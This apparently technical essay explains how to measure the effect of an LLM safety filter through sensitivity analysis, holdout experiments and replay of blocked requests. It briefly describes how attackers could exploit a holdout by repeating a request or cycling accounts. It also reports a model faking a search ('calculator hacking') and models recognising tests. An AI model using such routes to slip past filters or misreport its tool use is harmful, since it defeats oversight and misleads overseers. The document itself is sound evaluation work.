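The true figure of 800 is inside every range. The last range is narrow enough to settle the decision for a company that would keep the filter if it prevented 200 responses, but not for one that needs 500 to justify the cost.

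### Sensitivity analysis with one number

The last assumption in the table sets a minimum for how harmful the screened requests would have been. *Sensitivity analysis* instead recalculates the effect for each of a series of assumed values.

Let G be the unfiltered harm rate of the screened requests divided by that of unscreened requests from the same trust tier. If G is the same in both tiers, the missing rate is G times the adjusted rate of 0.41%, so

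ETT = 0.20% − G × 0.41%

| G | Unfiltered harm rate of screened requests | ETT, in points | Harmful responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.41% | −0.21 | 210 |
| 1.71 | 0.70% | −0.50 | 500 |
| 2.44 (the truth) | 1.00% | −0.80 | 800 |
| 3.41 | 1.40% | −1.20 | 1,200 |

G = 1 means no hidden difference remains after adjusting for trust. The filter stops looking useful only if G falls below 0.49, which would mean the router picked requests less than half as harmful as similar ones it left alone.

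For a filter that only blocks, the first two assumptions already imply that G is between 0.49 and 3.41, so the sign of the effect was never in doubt. The threshold of 0.49 matters more for filters that alter responses or fall back to another model, because these can add harm. For a blocking filter, the relevant threshold is the G that would change the company's decision, which is 1.71 if the company needs 500 prevented responses.

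G can differ between kinds of request. In the invented log, it is 2.3 for low-trust accounts and 8 for high-trust ones. The overall figure is only 2.44 because high-trust accounts contribute few of the expected harmful responses.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the same ratio ε0 and gives the formula for the effect on the treated in an exercise. The ETT requires only this ratio, but the average effect on all traffic would require a second one, for how the filter would perform on requests it doesn't screen.

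The textbook also gives a result, by Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele, that helps judge which values of G are believable. Suppose a hidden trait is *a* times as common among screened requests as among matched unscreened ones, and makes a harmful response *b* times as likely. The trait can raise G to at most ab/(a + b − 1), which is less than both *a* and *b*. If dangerous intent is 2.3 times as common among screened requests and makes harm ten times as likely, G is at most about 2.0. In the invented log, users without dangerous intent never get harmful responses, so *b* has no limit and G reaches 2.3 for low-trust accounts. An analyst who can argue that dangerous intent is at most three times as common among screened requests can therefore rule out any G above 3, however strongly that intent affects harm.

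### Published models and sharp bounds

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, use nearly the same parameter for decisions such as lending, where a bank learns whether someone would default only if it lends to them. They assume that people without loans would default at a rate between two chosen multiples of the rate among similar people with loans. For the filter, multiples of 1 and 3 would put the ETT between −1.03 and −0.21.

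Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden confounding, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated the "breakdown" level, the amount of hidden confounding at which this gap would disappear.

Other models limit how strongly the hidden variable affects *who gets treated*. The best known is the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes that knowing the hidden variable would change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ in either direction. The odds of screening a low-trust request are 0.8 overall, so with Γ = 2 the odds would have to stay between 0.4 and 1.6 whatever the sender intends. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to choose treatment rules that are robust to hidden confounding.

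For an outcome as rare as a harmful response, this amounts to assuming that G is between 1/Γ and Γ. Rambachan and colleagues show that several models of selection can be converted into limits on outcomes in this way. They prefer to set these limits directly, because it is hard to say how hidden factors swayed a judge or a doctor. This is less difficult for a filter, because the company wrote the router.

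Using a single Γ for both tiers can waste information, however. A dangerous request's odds of being screened are 2.3 times the normal odds in the low-trust tier and 8 times in the high-trust tier, so Γ has to be at least 8. The missing rate could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 3.3%, a wider range than the blocked share gives. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) point out in *Calibrated sensitivity models* that most models limit the maximum confounding in this way, and they develop versions that limit the average.

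Much recent work aims at *sharp* bounds, the narrowest that the data and assumptions allow. Hess and colleagues derive a formula for the sharp bound on how well a treatment rule would perform, and warn that looser bounds can make the chosen rule too cautious. Sharp bounds are simple for a yes-or-no outcome, but if the company graded harm on a scale, they would depend on the quantiles of the scores, according to *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022). If the analyst's model of the quantiles is wrong, the paper's method gives a wider range than necessary.

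Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, avoid choosing a strength for the hidden confounding by assuming that the hidden variable divides people into a limited number of types. With few types, the range of possible effects is narrower than a version of Manski's, but above a certain number of types, the two ranges are the same. The method relies on finding distinct groups in the outcome data. A single yes-or-no outcome doesn't reveal any, so a company would probably need graded harm scores.

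Bonvini and Kennedy (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding*, limit the share of cases for which treatment isn't as good as random after adjustment. This works badly when harm is rare. If 1% of the screened requests are confounded, all or none of that 1% might have been harmful, so the range for the effect is at least one percentage point wide, which is more than the true effect of 0.8 points.

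### If the hidden cause is rare

Most users have no dangerous intent, so hidden intent may be too rare to matter much. A quantity is *ε-identified* if the data and the assumptions fix it to within ε on either side. In *ε-Identifiability of Causal Quantities*, Li, Mueller and colleagues (2026) prove that if a hidden cause is the only confounder and is rare enough, the rate the treated would have had without treatment is within ε of a number computed from the log. For the filter, that number is almost exactly the harm rate of the unscreened requests, so under these conditions the simple comparison of screened and unscreened requests is nearly right.

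The condition is strict because, when the company screens 10% of its traffic, requests with the hidden cause can make up no more than about 0.047 × ε of all requests. In the invented log, 3,800 of the 1,000,000 requests, or 0.38%, come from users with dangerous intent, which gives an ε of about 8 percentage points. The theorem then places the missing rate between zero and about 8%. This range contains the true rate of 1.0%, but the blocked share already limits the rate to between 0.2% and 1.4%. Getting within half a point would require such requests to be rarer than about one in 4,200, compared with one in 263 in the log.

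Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a medicine for which only 1% of patients have a family history that affects both who takes it and who recovers. The recovery rate if everyone took the medicine is then within 2.5 percentage points of 62%, which is precise enough to be useful because recovery is common. Harmful responses are much rarer, and a small group of users causes nearly all of them. For the bounds to be useful here, malicious intent would have to be rare compared with the harm rate the analyst wants to estimate. It may well be rare in real traffic, but it can't be that rare if malicious users cause the harm.

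The theorem's proof also works in general only for a hidden cause with two values. Li and colleagues state the theorem for any number of values and require only one of them to be rare, but their proof treats all the other values as a single group with no confounding inside it. If the theorem held as stated, one could divide intent into ever finer grades until one was rare enough, and conclude that confounding had gone away. But if users range from curious to reckless to malicious, there can still be confounding among the curious and reckless users, however rare the malicious ones are.

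### Choosing G

The main objection to sensitivity analysis is that the analyst chooses G rather than measuring it, so a company that wants its filter to look good can pick 3 and a critic can pick 1. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) treats finding a plausible region for such parameters as a separate task.

*Benchmarking* compares the hidden confounder with a logged one. The analyst leaves out a logged variable and sees how much the estimate changes. Without the trust tiers, the estimate of the missing rate falls from 0.41% to 0.10%, a factor of 4.1. If hidden intent could matter as much as trust does, G could be as high as 4.1 or as low as 0.24. That range includes both the maximum of 1,200 prevented responses and values of G well below 0.49, so the benchmark doesn't help the company much.

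The result also depends on how the analyst measures confounding. In the invented log, hidden intent is a weaker confounder than trust when measured as a ratio, at 2.4 against 4.1. It is almost twice as strong in percentage points, because leaving out intent shifts the estimated ETT by 0.59 points, compared with 0.31 for trust. McClean and colleagues warn that a researcher can abuse this freedom by picking the measure or the variable that makes a finding look robust. Leaving out one variable at a time can also mislead when several are similar. If an account's age can stand in for its trust tier, for instance, dropping either one changes the estimate little. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes the one-at-a-time method as intuitive but apparently without formal justification.

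Analysts also often ignore the uncertainty in the benchmark. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, discuss a study in which women who had lost a sibling got 0.52 fewer years of education. The study hadn't recorded whether the sibling was disabled, which might affect both the loss and the woman's education. As a benchmark, they use whether the mother had a teenage birth, which was associated with 0.23 fewer years. Confounding as large as the benchmark wouldn't explain away the finding on those estimates, but it could at the unfavourable ends of the two confidence intervals, where the benchmark is 0.38 and the finding is 0.34. McClean and colleagues build the benchmark into the model so that the final range includes this uncertainty. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) compares groups of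 logged variables with the amount of confounding that would overturn a result.

The other response, which requires no choice of G, is to report the value that would overturn the conclusion and let readers judge it. In the invented log that value is 0.49, or about 0.57 after allowing for sampling error. Epidemiologists often report a related figure, the *E-value*, which here is about 3.5. A hidden trait could explain away the apparent benefit only if it had at least a 3.5-fold association with either screening or harm. For comparison, an early study of smoking and lung cancer has an E-value of about 21. Critics object that the E-value only restates the size of the estimated effect, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* concedes that this is partly true.

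A reassuring figure can still be wrong if the analyst has left out something important. Zhang and Small describe a 1976 study by Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling in which terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 210 days, compared with about 50 for similar patients who didn't. Randomised trials later found no effect. Hidden differences would have had to add 100 days of life to explain the 1976 result away, which sounds like a lot, but the study hadn't adjusted for the stage of the disease. An analyst who has adjusted only for account trust is in a similar position. In the earlier example, where the company exempted vetted security firms, G was 0.15 because the screened requests would have had a harm rate of 3% and the exempt ones had 20%.

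The values of G that matter most to a company are usually above 1, where benchmarks and overturning values do little to show which value is right. Raising G from 1 to 2.44 nearly quadruples the estimated number of prevented responses, and the log contains no evidence for choosing between the two. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) brings in outside evidence by using a randomised trial to test whether the confounding in ordinary records exceeds a given strength. A company that runs its own filter can measure G itself by switching the filter off for a random sample of the requests it would have screened.

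## Adding a randomised experiment

A company that controls its own filter can learn what the log doesn't contain by switching the filter off at random, either for a sample of all its traffic or only for requests that the router has already selected for screening. Both experiments measure the ETT, but sampling from all traffic produces about twice as many extra harmful responses for the same precision.

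### Switching the filter off for a sample of all traffic

Suppose the invented company picks 200,000 requests at random and leaves the filter off for them. The grader finds about 380 harmful responses, a rate of 0.19%. If one switch turns off both the router and the filter, the company can't tell which of these requests it would have screened, but it can still put the 0.19% into the two-valued identity. The share screened is 0.1, so without the filter the screened requests would have had a harmful-response rate of (0.19% − 0.09%) / 0.1 = 1.0%. Dawid's form of the identity gives the ETT directly as (0.11% − 0.19%) / 0.1 = −0.80 points.

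Dawid defines the ETT using a variable that accounts for all the confounding, which here could be hidden intent or a more detailed description of the user. He cites Geneletti and Dawid (2011), *Defining and identifying the effect of treatment on the treated*, for the result that the ETT is the same whichever such variable is chosen. Analysts who disagree about what hidden intent is will therefore still get the same answer from the experiment.

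Using the 0.19% itself as the missing rate would wrongly suggest that the filter raised the harm rate of screened requests from 0.19% to 0.20%. Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2022) explain why this kind of substitution fails in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data for Identification and Estimation*. The router decided which requests to treat in the log, but the experiment assigned treatment at random, so the treated groups are different.

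They also prove a version of the identity that works separately within groups, such as trust tiers, so the experiment can have a different mix of accounts from the log. For low-trust accounts, the experiment would find an unfiltered rate of 0.79%, which the identity converts to 1.15% for the screened requests. For high-trust accounts, 0.059% becomes 0.40%. Weighting the converted rates by 80% and 20% gives 1.0% again.

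Within each group, though, the traffic has to be the same in the log and the experiment. Suppose the harm rate of unscreened requests rises from 0.10% in the log to 0.11% in the experiment. The identity attributes the whole increase to the screened tenth of the traffic and gives a missing rate of 1.09%. A log from the same days as the experiment is safer.

Dividing by the share screened also magnifies sampling error. With 200,000 requests, the overall harm rate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. Dividing by 0.1 makes the ETT's margin about 0.2 points. If the company screened only 1% of its traffic, with the same harm rates in each group, it would need about 10.5 million requests to get the same margin for the ETT.

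The experiment also lets harmful responses through. About 20,000 of the 200,000 requests would normally have had the filter on and produced 40 harmful responses. With the filter off, they produce 200, or 160 more. The version with 10.5 million requests would produce about 840 extra harmful responses.

### Recording the router's decision, then overriding it

In the second experiment, the router runs as usual and logs whether it would screen each request. The company then keeps the filter off for a random sample, or *holdout*, of the requests the router selected, and filters the rest as normal. The difference in harm rates between the two groups is the ETT. Because requests are assigned to the groups at random, hidden intent is equally common in both, apart from sampling error.

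A holdout of 9,500 requests would produce about 95 harmful responses. That gives a rate of 1.0% with a margin of about 0.2 points, the same as the first experiment. With the filter on, the same requests would produce 19, so the holdout would cause 76 extra harmful responses.

The first experiment is less efficient because 180 of its 380 harmful responses come from requests the company never screens. These responses add random variation but no information about the filter. If the company had recorded the router's decisions, it could have excluded those requests and narrowed the margin to about 0.14 points. The holdout needs about 9,500 requests whatever share of traffic the company screens, though a company that screens 1% will take longer to collect them.

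The company can reduce the harm further by running the filter before choosing which decisions to override. If the filter doesn't affect the requests it passes, its whole effect comes from the ones it blocks, so the company only has to release some of those. Releasing about 31 at random would give roughly the same margin of error, with about 21 extra harmful responses.

| Invented running example | Responses to grade in the unfiltered sample | Extra harmful responses | Margin of error for the ETT |
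|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off for a sample of all traffic | 200,000 | 160 | ±0.2 points |
| Filter off for a sample of screened requests | 9,500 | 76 | ±0.2 points |
| A sample of blocked requests released | 31 | 21 | ±0.2 points |

The last design would miss any effect the filter has on requests it passes, such as unannounced changes to a response, while the 9,500-request holdout would include it. The margin of error is also rough because it is based on only 31 requests.

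Either holdout would also measure G, the harm ratio that the analyst had to assume in the sensitivity analysis. The estimate is 2.44, with a range of about 1.95 to 2.9, so the filter prevented between 600 and 1,000 harmful responses. A company that needs 500 to justify the filter would know to keep it.

The company can also turn the filter *on* for some requests that the router would have left unscreened. This measures the filter's effect on unscreened traffic (−0.08 points in the example), which the company needs to know before it screens more. The filter will wrongly block some of these requests, but if it only blocks, it won't cause any extra harmful responses.

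### Counterfactual randomisation

The second design uses a procedure that predates safety filters. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines. A gambler's preference between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The machines detect both conditions and pay out less often to gamblers who play the machine they prefer.

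The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors send random players to random machines, find that they win 30% of the time, and approve the casino. Ordinary gamblers, who choose for themselves, win only 15% of the time. The two machines pay out equally often in both sets of data, so a gambler can't learn from either set which one to play.

The solution is to stop gamblers just before they play, record which machine they were about to choose, and then assign them a machine at random. The casino's payout table implies that gamblers win 45% of the time on the machine they didn't intend to play. Since half the gamblers are drawn to each machine, the two-valued identity gives the same 45%: 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 45% = 30%. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that this algebra works for two options, but more than two require either the causal diagram or the experiment.

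A gambler has to notice an inclination and report it honestly, but a router's inclination can be read from a log. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, call the general procedure *counterfactual randomisation*. It records the natural decision and randomises only the value that later steps receive, whereas an ordinary randomised experiment replaces the natural decision without recording it.

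The experimenter can even change the value that one later step receives while leaving it unchanged for another. In one of their examples, auditors suspect that an AI system for speeding tickets is biased against certain car colours. They recolour the car in the video, which changes the system's input but not how fast the car was driven. Similarly, a router's decision might both switch on the filter and raise the account's suspicion score. For accounts in the holdout, the company could keep the filter off but still let the decision raise the score, so that it continues to watch those accounts.

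None of this works unless the router produces a decision that the company can record before the router acts. Park and Lee list the experimental capabilities their methods need because a counterfactual can have a precise mathematical definition even when an experimenter has no way to produce it.

### The objection that the ETT is untestable

The ETT concerns what would have happened to screened requests without the filter. A request can't be both screened and unscreened, so it may seem that no experiment could measure this. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) describe the general problem in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. The evidence (this request was screened) contradicts the action (the filter is off), and no experiment can reproduce both. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objects to counterfactuals altogether, because nobody can observe them or check the assumptions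 people make about them.

Dawid has since explained how to keep the ETT without the contradiction. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) describes it as the effect of treatment on those *selected* for treatment. Selection comes before treatment, so someone could intervene between the two. For example, someone could stop a patient from taking aspirin after the doctor had picked them to receive it, though this would be unusual. The ETT compares selected people who get the treatment with selected people who don't, and it needs only one outcome from each person.

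This depends on keeping a separate record of who was selected. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) criticises Dawid for ultimately dropping the selection variable from the theory, because the theory can't express the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) without it. The paper shows that when the variable is kept, Dawid's approach and the potential-outcome approach differ only in their labels.

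An experiment can agree with the log and still be wrong. The same paper gives the example of a supplement maker that finds its customers have lower cholesterol than other people and hires a firm to run a trial. The firm wants repeat business, so it alters the measuring software until the trial matches the earlier result. A filter experiment could go wrong without anyone intending it, for example if switching off the filter also changed the model's instructions. The company should check that switching off the filter changes nothing else, and graders shouldn't know which responses came from the holdout.

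Raghavan and Bareinboim answer the objection by working out which counterfactual quantities an experiment can sample. They start from the premise that a unit can go through any given process only once. For example, a patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it. They prove that, given enough control over the system, an experimenter can sample a combination of variables unless it requires the same variable under two different conditions. The ETT requires the router's natural decision and the outcome with the filter off, which are different variables, so an experiment can record both for the same request. No experiment can record both Y1 and Y0 for the same request, because they are the same variable, the outcome, under two different conditions.

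The objection therefore applies to individual requests but not to the average. A live holdout experiment can show that the filter prevented about 800 harmful responses, but not which requests outside the holdout would have produced them.

### What a holdout leaves open

The average is nearly all a company needs when its filter only blocks. But if the filter falls back to a weaker model, a company that looks only at the average can miss harm the filter caused, such as the 20 harmful responses in the earlier fallback example.

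*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) makes the same distinction when it lists what a researcher could add to existing data. It says that a trial can measure the effect of setting a treatment, but that researchers can only make assumptions about the chance that a treatment would help where its absence would not. The usual assumption, called *monotonicity*, is that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. A blocking filter satisfies this automatically if blocked requests cause no harm, but a fallback filter may not.

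Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that combining experiments offers no general way around this limit. They give an algorithm that takes a diagram and any mix of logs, ordinary experiments and counterfactual randomisation, and finds a formula for the desired quantity whenever one exists. They then show that if a quantity cannot be sampled even with the fullest experimental control, no formula for it exists without further assumptions.

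The data can still narrow the range of answers. We assume for now that the filter might cause harm as well as prevent it. In the invented log, 99,800 screened requests didn't lead to a harmful response. The bounds in the 2026 paper imply that between 800 and 1,000 of those requests would have led to one without the filter. The number is 800 if the 200 harmful responses that users did get would have happened anyway, and 1,000 if the filter caused all 200.

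The paper also gives a formula for the range without counterfactual randomisation, which here is 0 to 1,900. Comparing the two ranges overstates the new method's advantage when the filter is either on or off, because the formula leaves out the two-valued identity. That identity gives the same 1.0% from the first experiment, and so the same range of 800 to 1,000. Recording the router's decisions narrows the range only when the filter has more than two settings.

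A holdout also measures little of the downstream harm, which may come months after the experiment ends. Ghassami and colleagues study how to combine a short experiment with a long-running log. Their example is estimating the effect of class size on eighth-grade test scores, using an experiment that recorded scores only up to third grade. One of their methods assumes that hidden differences between the groups shift the early and late outcomes by the same amount, which could be reasonable for two test scores on the same scale.

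The method assumes that hidden intent raises the rates of harmful responses and serious damage by the same amount, which isn't reasonable. In the earlier scenario, hidden intent raised the rate of harmful responses by 0.9 points but the rate of damage by only 0.005 points. Five people would have caused damage without the filter, and the filter stopped one of them. If none of the unscreened requests led to damage, the method's estimate would be that the filter had prevented 896 cases.

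An older method that Ghassami and colleagues review assumes that, among people with the same early outcome, knowing who was treated doesn't help predict how they would fare later. They point out that, barring coincidences, this rules out any hidden variable that directly influences both the treatment and the late outcome. Hidden intent directly influences both, so the assumption is unlikely to hold here.

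### Three treatments

Suppose the company changes its filter so that, of the 1,200 requests it stops, it sends 900 to a weaker model and blocks the other 300. Each request now gets one of three treatments: pass, fall back or block. For each of the two interventions, the company wants to know how many requests would have received harmful responses if the filter had let them pass.

The company runs the first experiment, turning the filter off for a sample of all traffic. Scaled up to a million requests, this gives 1,900 harmful responses. Passed requests account for 1,100 of these, so stopped requests account for the other 800. The experiment doesn't show how the 800 divide between fallbacks and blocks. Blocked requests could account for anywhere from 0 to 300, and fallback requests for the remaining 500 to 800. The company therefore can't tell whether the 300 requests it blocked were its most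 dangerous or all harmless.

The company has to record the filter's verdict on each request before overriding it, and then compare the released requests that the filter had marked for fallback with those it had marked for blocking. Running the experiment on more traffic without that record wouldn't help, because there would still be one equation and two unknowns. Blocking everything would only show that blocked requests produce no harmful responses, and sending everything to the weaker model would only show how that model behaves.

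### An input filter followed by an output filter

Many systems check the request first and the response afterwards, so they apply two treatments. Shpitser and Pearl extend their analysis of the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) to several treatments at once and to combinations of logged and experimental data. The main question for two filters is whether the first can change the decision about the second.

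In the first case, a company's router decides at the start whether each of the two filters will be on, using only the account and the request. For the requests that had both filters on, the company wants to know what would have happened with both off.

| Third invented company | Requests | Harmful responses with both filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter in force | 80,000 | 80 |
| Input filter only | 10,000 | 50 |
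| Output filter only | 6,000 | 30 |
| Both filters | 4,000 | 120 |

The log shows only the 80 in the first row. If the company switches both filters off for everyone, it learns the total of 280, which leaves three unknowns. Two more experiments supply the rest:

- With the input filter off for everyone and the output filter run as usual, the requests that the output filter leaves alone produce 80 + 50 = 130 harmful responses.
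- With the output filter off for everyone and the input filter run as usual, the requests that the input filter leaves alone produce 80 + 30 = 110.

The missing number is then 280 − 130 − 110 + 80 = 120, or 3% of the 4,000 requests. This calculation also combines the sampling errors of four estimates, so logging both decisions and switching off both filters for a random sample of those 4,000 requests would give a more precise result.

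Real output filters often use the draft response to decide how closely to check it. Suppose the input filter sends suspicious requests to a weaker model, and the output filter is in force only if that model's draft looks risky. The company has to let the weaker model answer to find out whether a request would have had both filters on, and let the stronger model answer to see the unfiltered outcome. A live request gets only one of these, so the draft would have to exist under two conditions at once, which Raghavan and Bareinboim's criterion rules out. No set of live experiments can therefore determine the unfiltered outcome for requests that would have had both filters on without further assumptions, although the company could run both models offline.

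The company can still measure the combined effect of both filters on all requests that the input filter would screen, by logging that filter's decision and then switching both filters off. It can also measure what the output filter adds for requests that both would screen, by leaving the input filter on and overriding only the output filter's decision. These two measurements are probably enough for most choices about which filter to keep.

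### Whether a holdout is acceptable

A holdout deliberately lets through harmful responses that the company could have stopped. In the running example, the filter prevented 800 harmful responses, of which one to five would have led to serious damage, depending on the scenario. At those rates, the 160 extra harmful responses from the first experiment would lead to an expected 0.2 to 1 cases of serious damage. The 76 from the second would lead to about 0.1 to 0.5, and the 21 from releasing blocked requests to about 0.03 to 0.13.

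A line in the terms of service is not enough to justify the experiment, because the people harmed by a misused response are usually outsiders who never agreed to take part. Patients in a medical trial, by contrast, give their consent and bear most of the risk themselves.

There is also a case for running the experiment. The invented company already lets through 1,100 harmful responses per million requests, most of them because it chooses not to screen that traffic. Its filter also stops 400 requests for no benefit, some of them from people with good reasons to ask. If the company has real doubts about whether the filter works, a small experiment could lead it to fix a bad filter or extend a good one. But if the result wouldn't change what the company does with the filter, the company has no excuse for the 76 extra harmful responses.

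The decision to use a holdout should depend more on the severity of the worst outcome than on the average. For spam or mild policy violations, a few dozen extra harmful responses may be acceptable in order to learn what the filter does. For biological weapons, a single case could kill a great many people, and no gain in precision justifies that risk. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* allows analysts to assign an infinite cost to an experiment that nobody can conduct, and a company could do the same for holdouts in its most dangerous categories.

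Results from mild categories don't transfer to dangerous ones, because the users, the requests and the filter's accuracy all differ. But leaving out the most dangerous requests may lose less information than expected. Suppose 200 of the 1,200 blocked requests concern biological weapons and the company runs its holdout on everything else. The excluded blocks prevented between 0 and 200 harmful responses, which leaves a range of 0.2 points for the ETT across all screened requests, plus sampling error.

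A company can use a gentler version of the second design when it introduces a new filter. In a shadow deployment like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe, the company can grade the responses that the new filter would have blocked. This shows their outcomes without the new filter, and no user loses a protection that was already in force. If an older filter is running at the same time, though, the baseline is that filter rather than no filter.

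Malicious users could also exploit a holdout. If the company leaves one in ten screened requests unfiltered, choosing at random each time, someone who sends the same request 22 times has a 90% chance of getting past the filter at least once. If the company spreads the same number of unfiltered requests over ten times as much traffic, the share falls to one in a hundred. An attacker then needs about 230 attempts for the same chance of success, and the company should be able to notice that many.

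Assigning whole accounts to the holdout stops people from repeating a blocked request until it gets through. However, an attacker can open many accounts, send a mild request that normally triggers a block from each one, and keep the account that gets an answer. To counter this, the company would have to move accounts in and out of the holdout often and keep new accounts out of it.

Assigning whole accounts instead of individual requests also makes the experiment larger, because requests from one account resemble each other. If each account sends ten screened requests and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the holdout needs about 5.5 times as many requests for the same precision, or about 52,000 instead of 9,500. It would then produce over 400 extra harmful responses instead of 76. Protecting the holdout against attackers in this way can therefore cause more harm than it prevents, unless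 the company accepts a wider margin of error or stops the experiment after a preset number of harmful responses.

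## Re-running blocked requests without the filter

In a *replay*, a company takes a request that the filter blocked, runs it again offline with the filter off, and grades the response without sending it to anyone. This lets the company run the same case again without the treatment, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

Suppose the company in the invented log replays its 1,200 blocked requests and gets 800 harmful responses. The log also contains 200 harmful responses to passed requests, so the total without the filter would be 1,000, and the ETT is 0.20% − 1.0% = −0.80 percentage points.

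Replaying the blocked requests requires no model of what the users intended, because their intent has already shaped the text. Adjusting for account trust missed 590 of the 800 prevented responses because it used other people's requests as stand-ins for the blocked ones.

Replaying blocked requests doesn't send anyone a harmful response, whereas even the least harmful live experiment would have released 21. The company can therefore replay requests about biological weapons, for which a holdout would be indefensible. Replaying them still produces dangerous text, so the company should restrict access to the responses and delete them after grading.

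Model output is usually partly random, so replaying a request once shows only one of many possible responses. If each of the 1,200 blocked requests had a two-thirds chance of getting a harmful response, replaying them all once would usually produce between about 768 and 832 harmful responses. The average over ten replays would usually fall between about 790 and 810.

### What has to match the live system

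The figure of 800 is correct only if five things hold:

- The model, its instructions and the software around it are the same as when the request arrived.
- The company has stored everything the model would have read.
- Any remaining randomness comes from the model, and not from the user or the outside world.
- The grader can tell harmful responses from harmless ones.
- The outcome depends on one response, and not on the conversation that would have followed.

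OpenAI has tested replay on a large scale for a different purpose, to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut older conversations off at a user's message, had the newer model write the next response, and used a grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same grader to real traffic.

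OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and observed rates across 60 comparisons. The median error was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, though, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly on categories whose rates changed a lot.

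The most relevant result for a safety filter comes from replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests are the same, so any gap between the replayed and live rates comes from the replay setup. This gap accounted for most of the largest forecasting errors. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between their software for generating responses and the software that served users. With a perfect setup, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

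The forecasts for disallowed content had smaller errors, but they were too low in 8 of 11 categories. For help with violent wrongdoing, the forecast matched the observed rate of 15.9 per 100,000, but for extremism the forecast was 1.3 and the observed rate was 4.6. If re-running a filter's blocked requests also produced rates that were too low, the company would underestimate the harm the filter prevented.

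*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers predicting the effect of a change to an AI agent from its logs. It proves that the prediction error can't exceed the mismatch in the rerun cases multiplied by those cases' share of the total, which limits how much a poor replay setup can distort the estimate. Suppose the setup changes the chance of a harmful response by at most 5 percentage points for any blocked request. Blocked requests are 1.2% of the screened ones, so the ETT is off by at most 0.05 × 1.2% = 0.06 percentage points, or 60 responses.

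They also tested how exactly a replay can reproduce a log. With the same inputs and random seeds, the same model reproduced all 99 of the logged runs they tried. When they changed only the low-level code that does the arithmetic, it reproduced 2, and a newer model reproduced none. The company can estimate an average without matching individual responses, but it needs the same model. Replaying last year's blocked requests on this year's model would show what the filter would prevent now, which may be a more useful number but isn't the ETT.

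*Missing context can bias a replay in either direction.* In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a second agent took over a workspace from a first. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of live runs, about 11.9% of test runs that began from a saved copy of the workspace, and 17.8% of test runs that began from a clean workspace. A chatbot's equivalent of the workspace is the system prompt, the earlier messages, and any files, memory or search results that the model would have read.

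Few logs seem to hold enough information for a replay. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored recorded agent runs on whether they contained enough to reconstruct the agent's decisions, and none of the runs met the conditions for a replay. The sample was small, and Solozobov didn't attempt any replays.

Results can also change because a web search may return different pages today, or because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it classified 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real traffic as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional test sets. They used ordinary traffic, and a request for a weapon recipe looks more like a test, so a company should repeat the measurement on its blocked requests.

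Telling the model about the filter can also change its behaviour. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the share of runs that a safety check stopped rose by 7 percentage points when the agent's instructions announced the check. If the live system prompt mentions the filter, the company has to decide whether to remove that mention when it re-runs requests with the filter off.

The company can check most of these conditions by replaying requests whose live outcome it knows. In the invented log, the 100,000 unscreened low-trust requests led to 500 harmful responses, so a faithful replay of all of them should also give 500, within about 60. The company shouldn't replay only the 500 requests that produced harmful responses, because if each had a 50% chance of producing one, even a perfect replay would give only about 250.

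### Grader errors

The grader can make mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless ones it clears. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper about making audio models refuse harmful requests, compares an automated grader with human labels on 500 responses. The grader flagged 183 of 186 harmful responses (98.4%) and cleared 271 of 314 harmless ones (86.3%). In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added something harmless on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous.

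Replays of blocked requests will produce many responses like those 43, because the model's own refusals are one reason 400 of the blocks prevented nothing. With this grader, the company would count 800 × 0.984 + 400 × 0.137 = 842 harmful responses and report an ETT of −0.84.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects such counts with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

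true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

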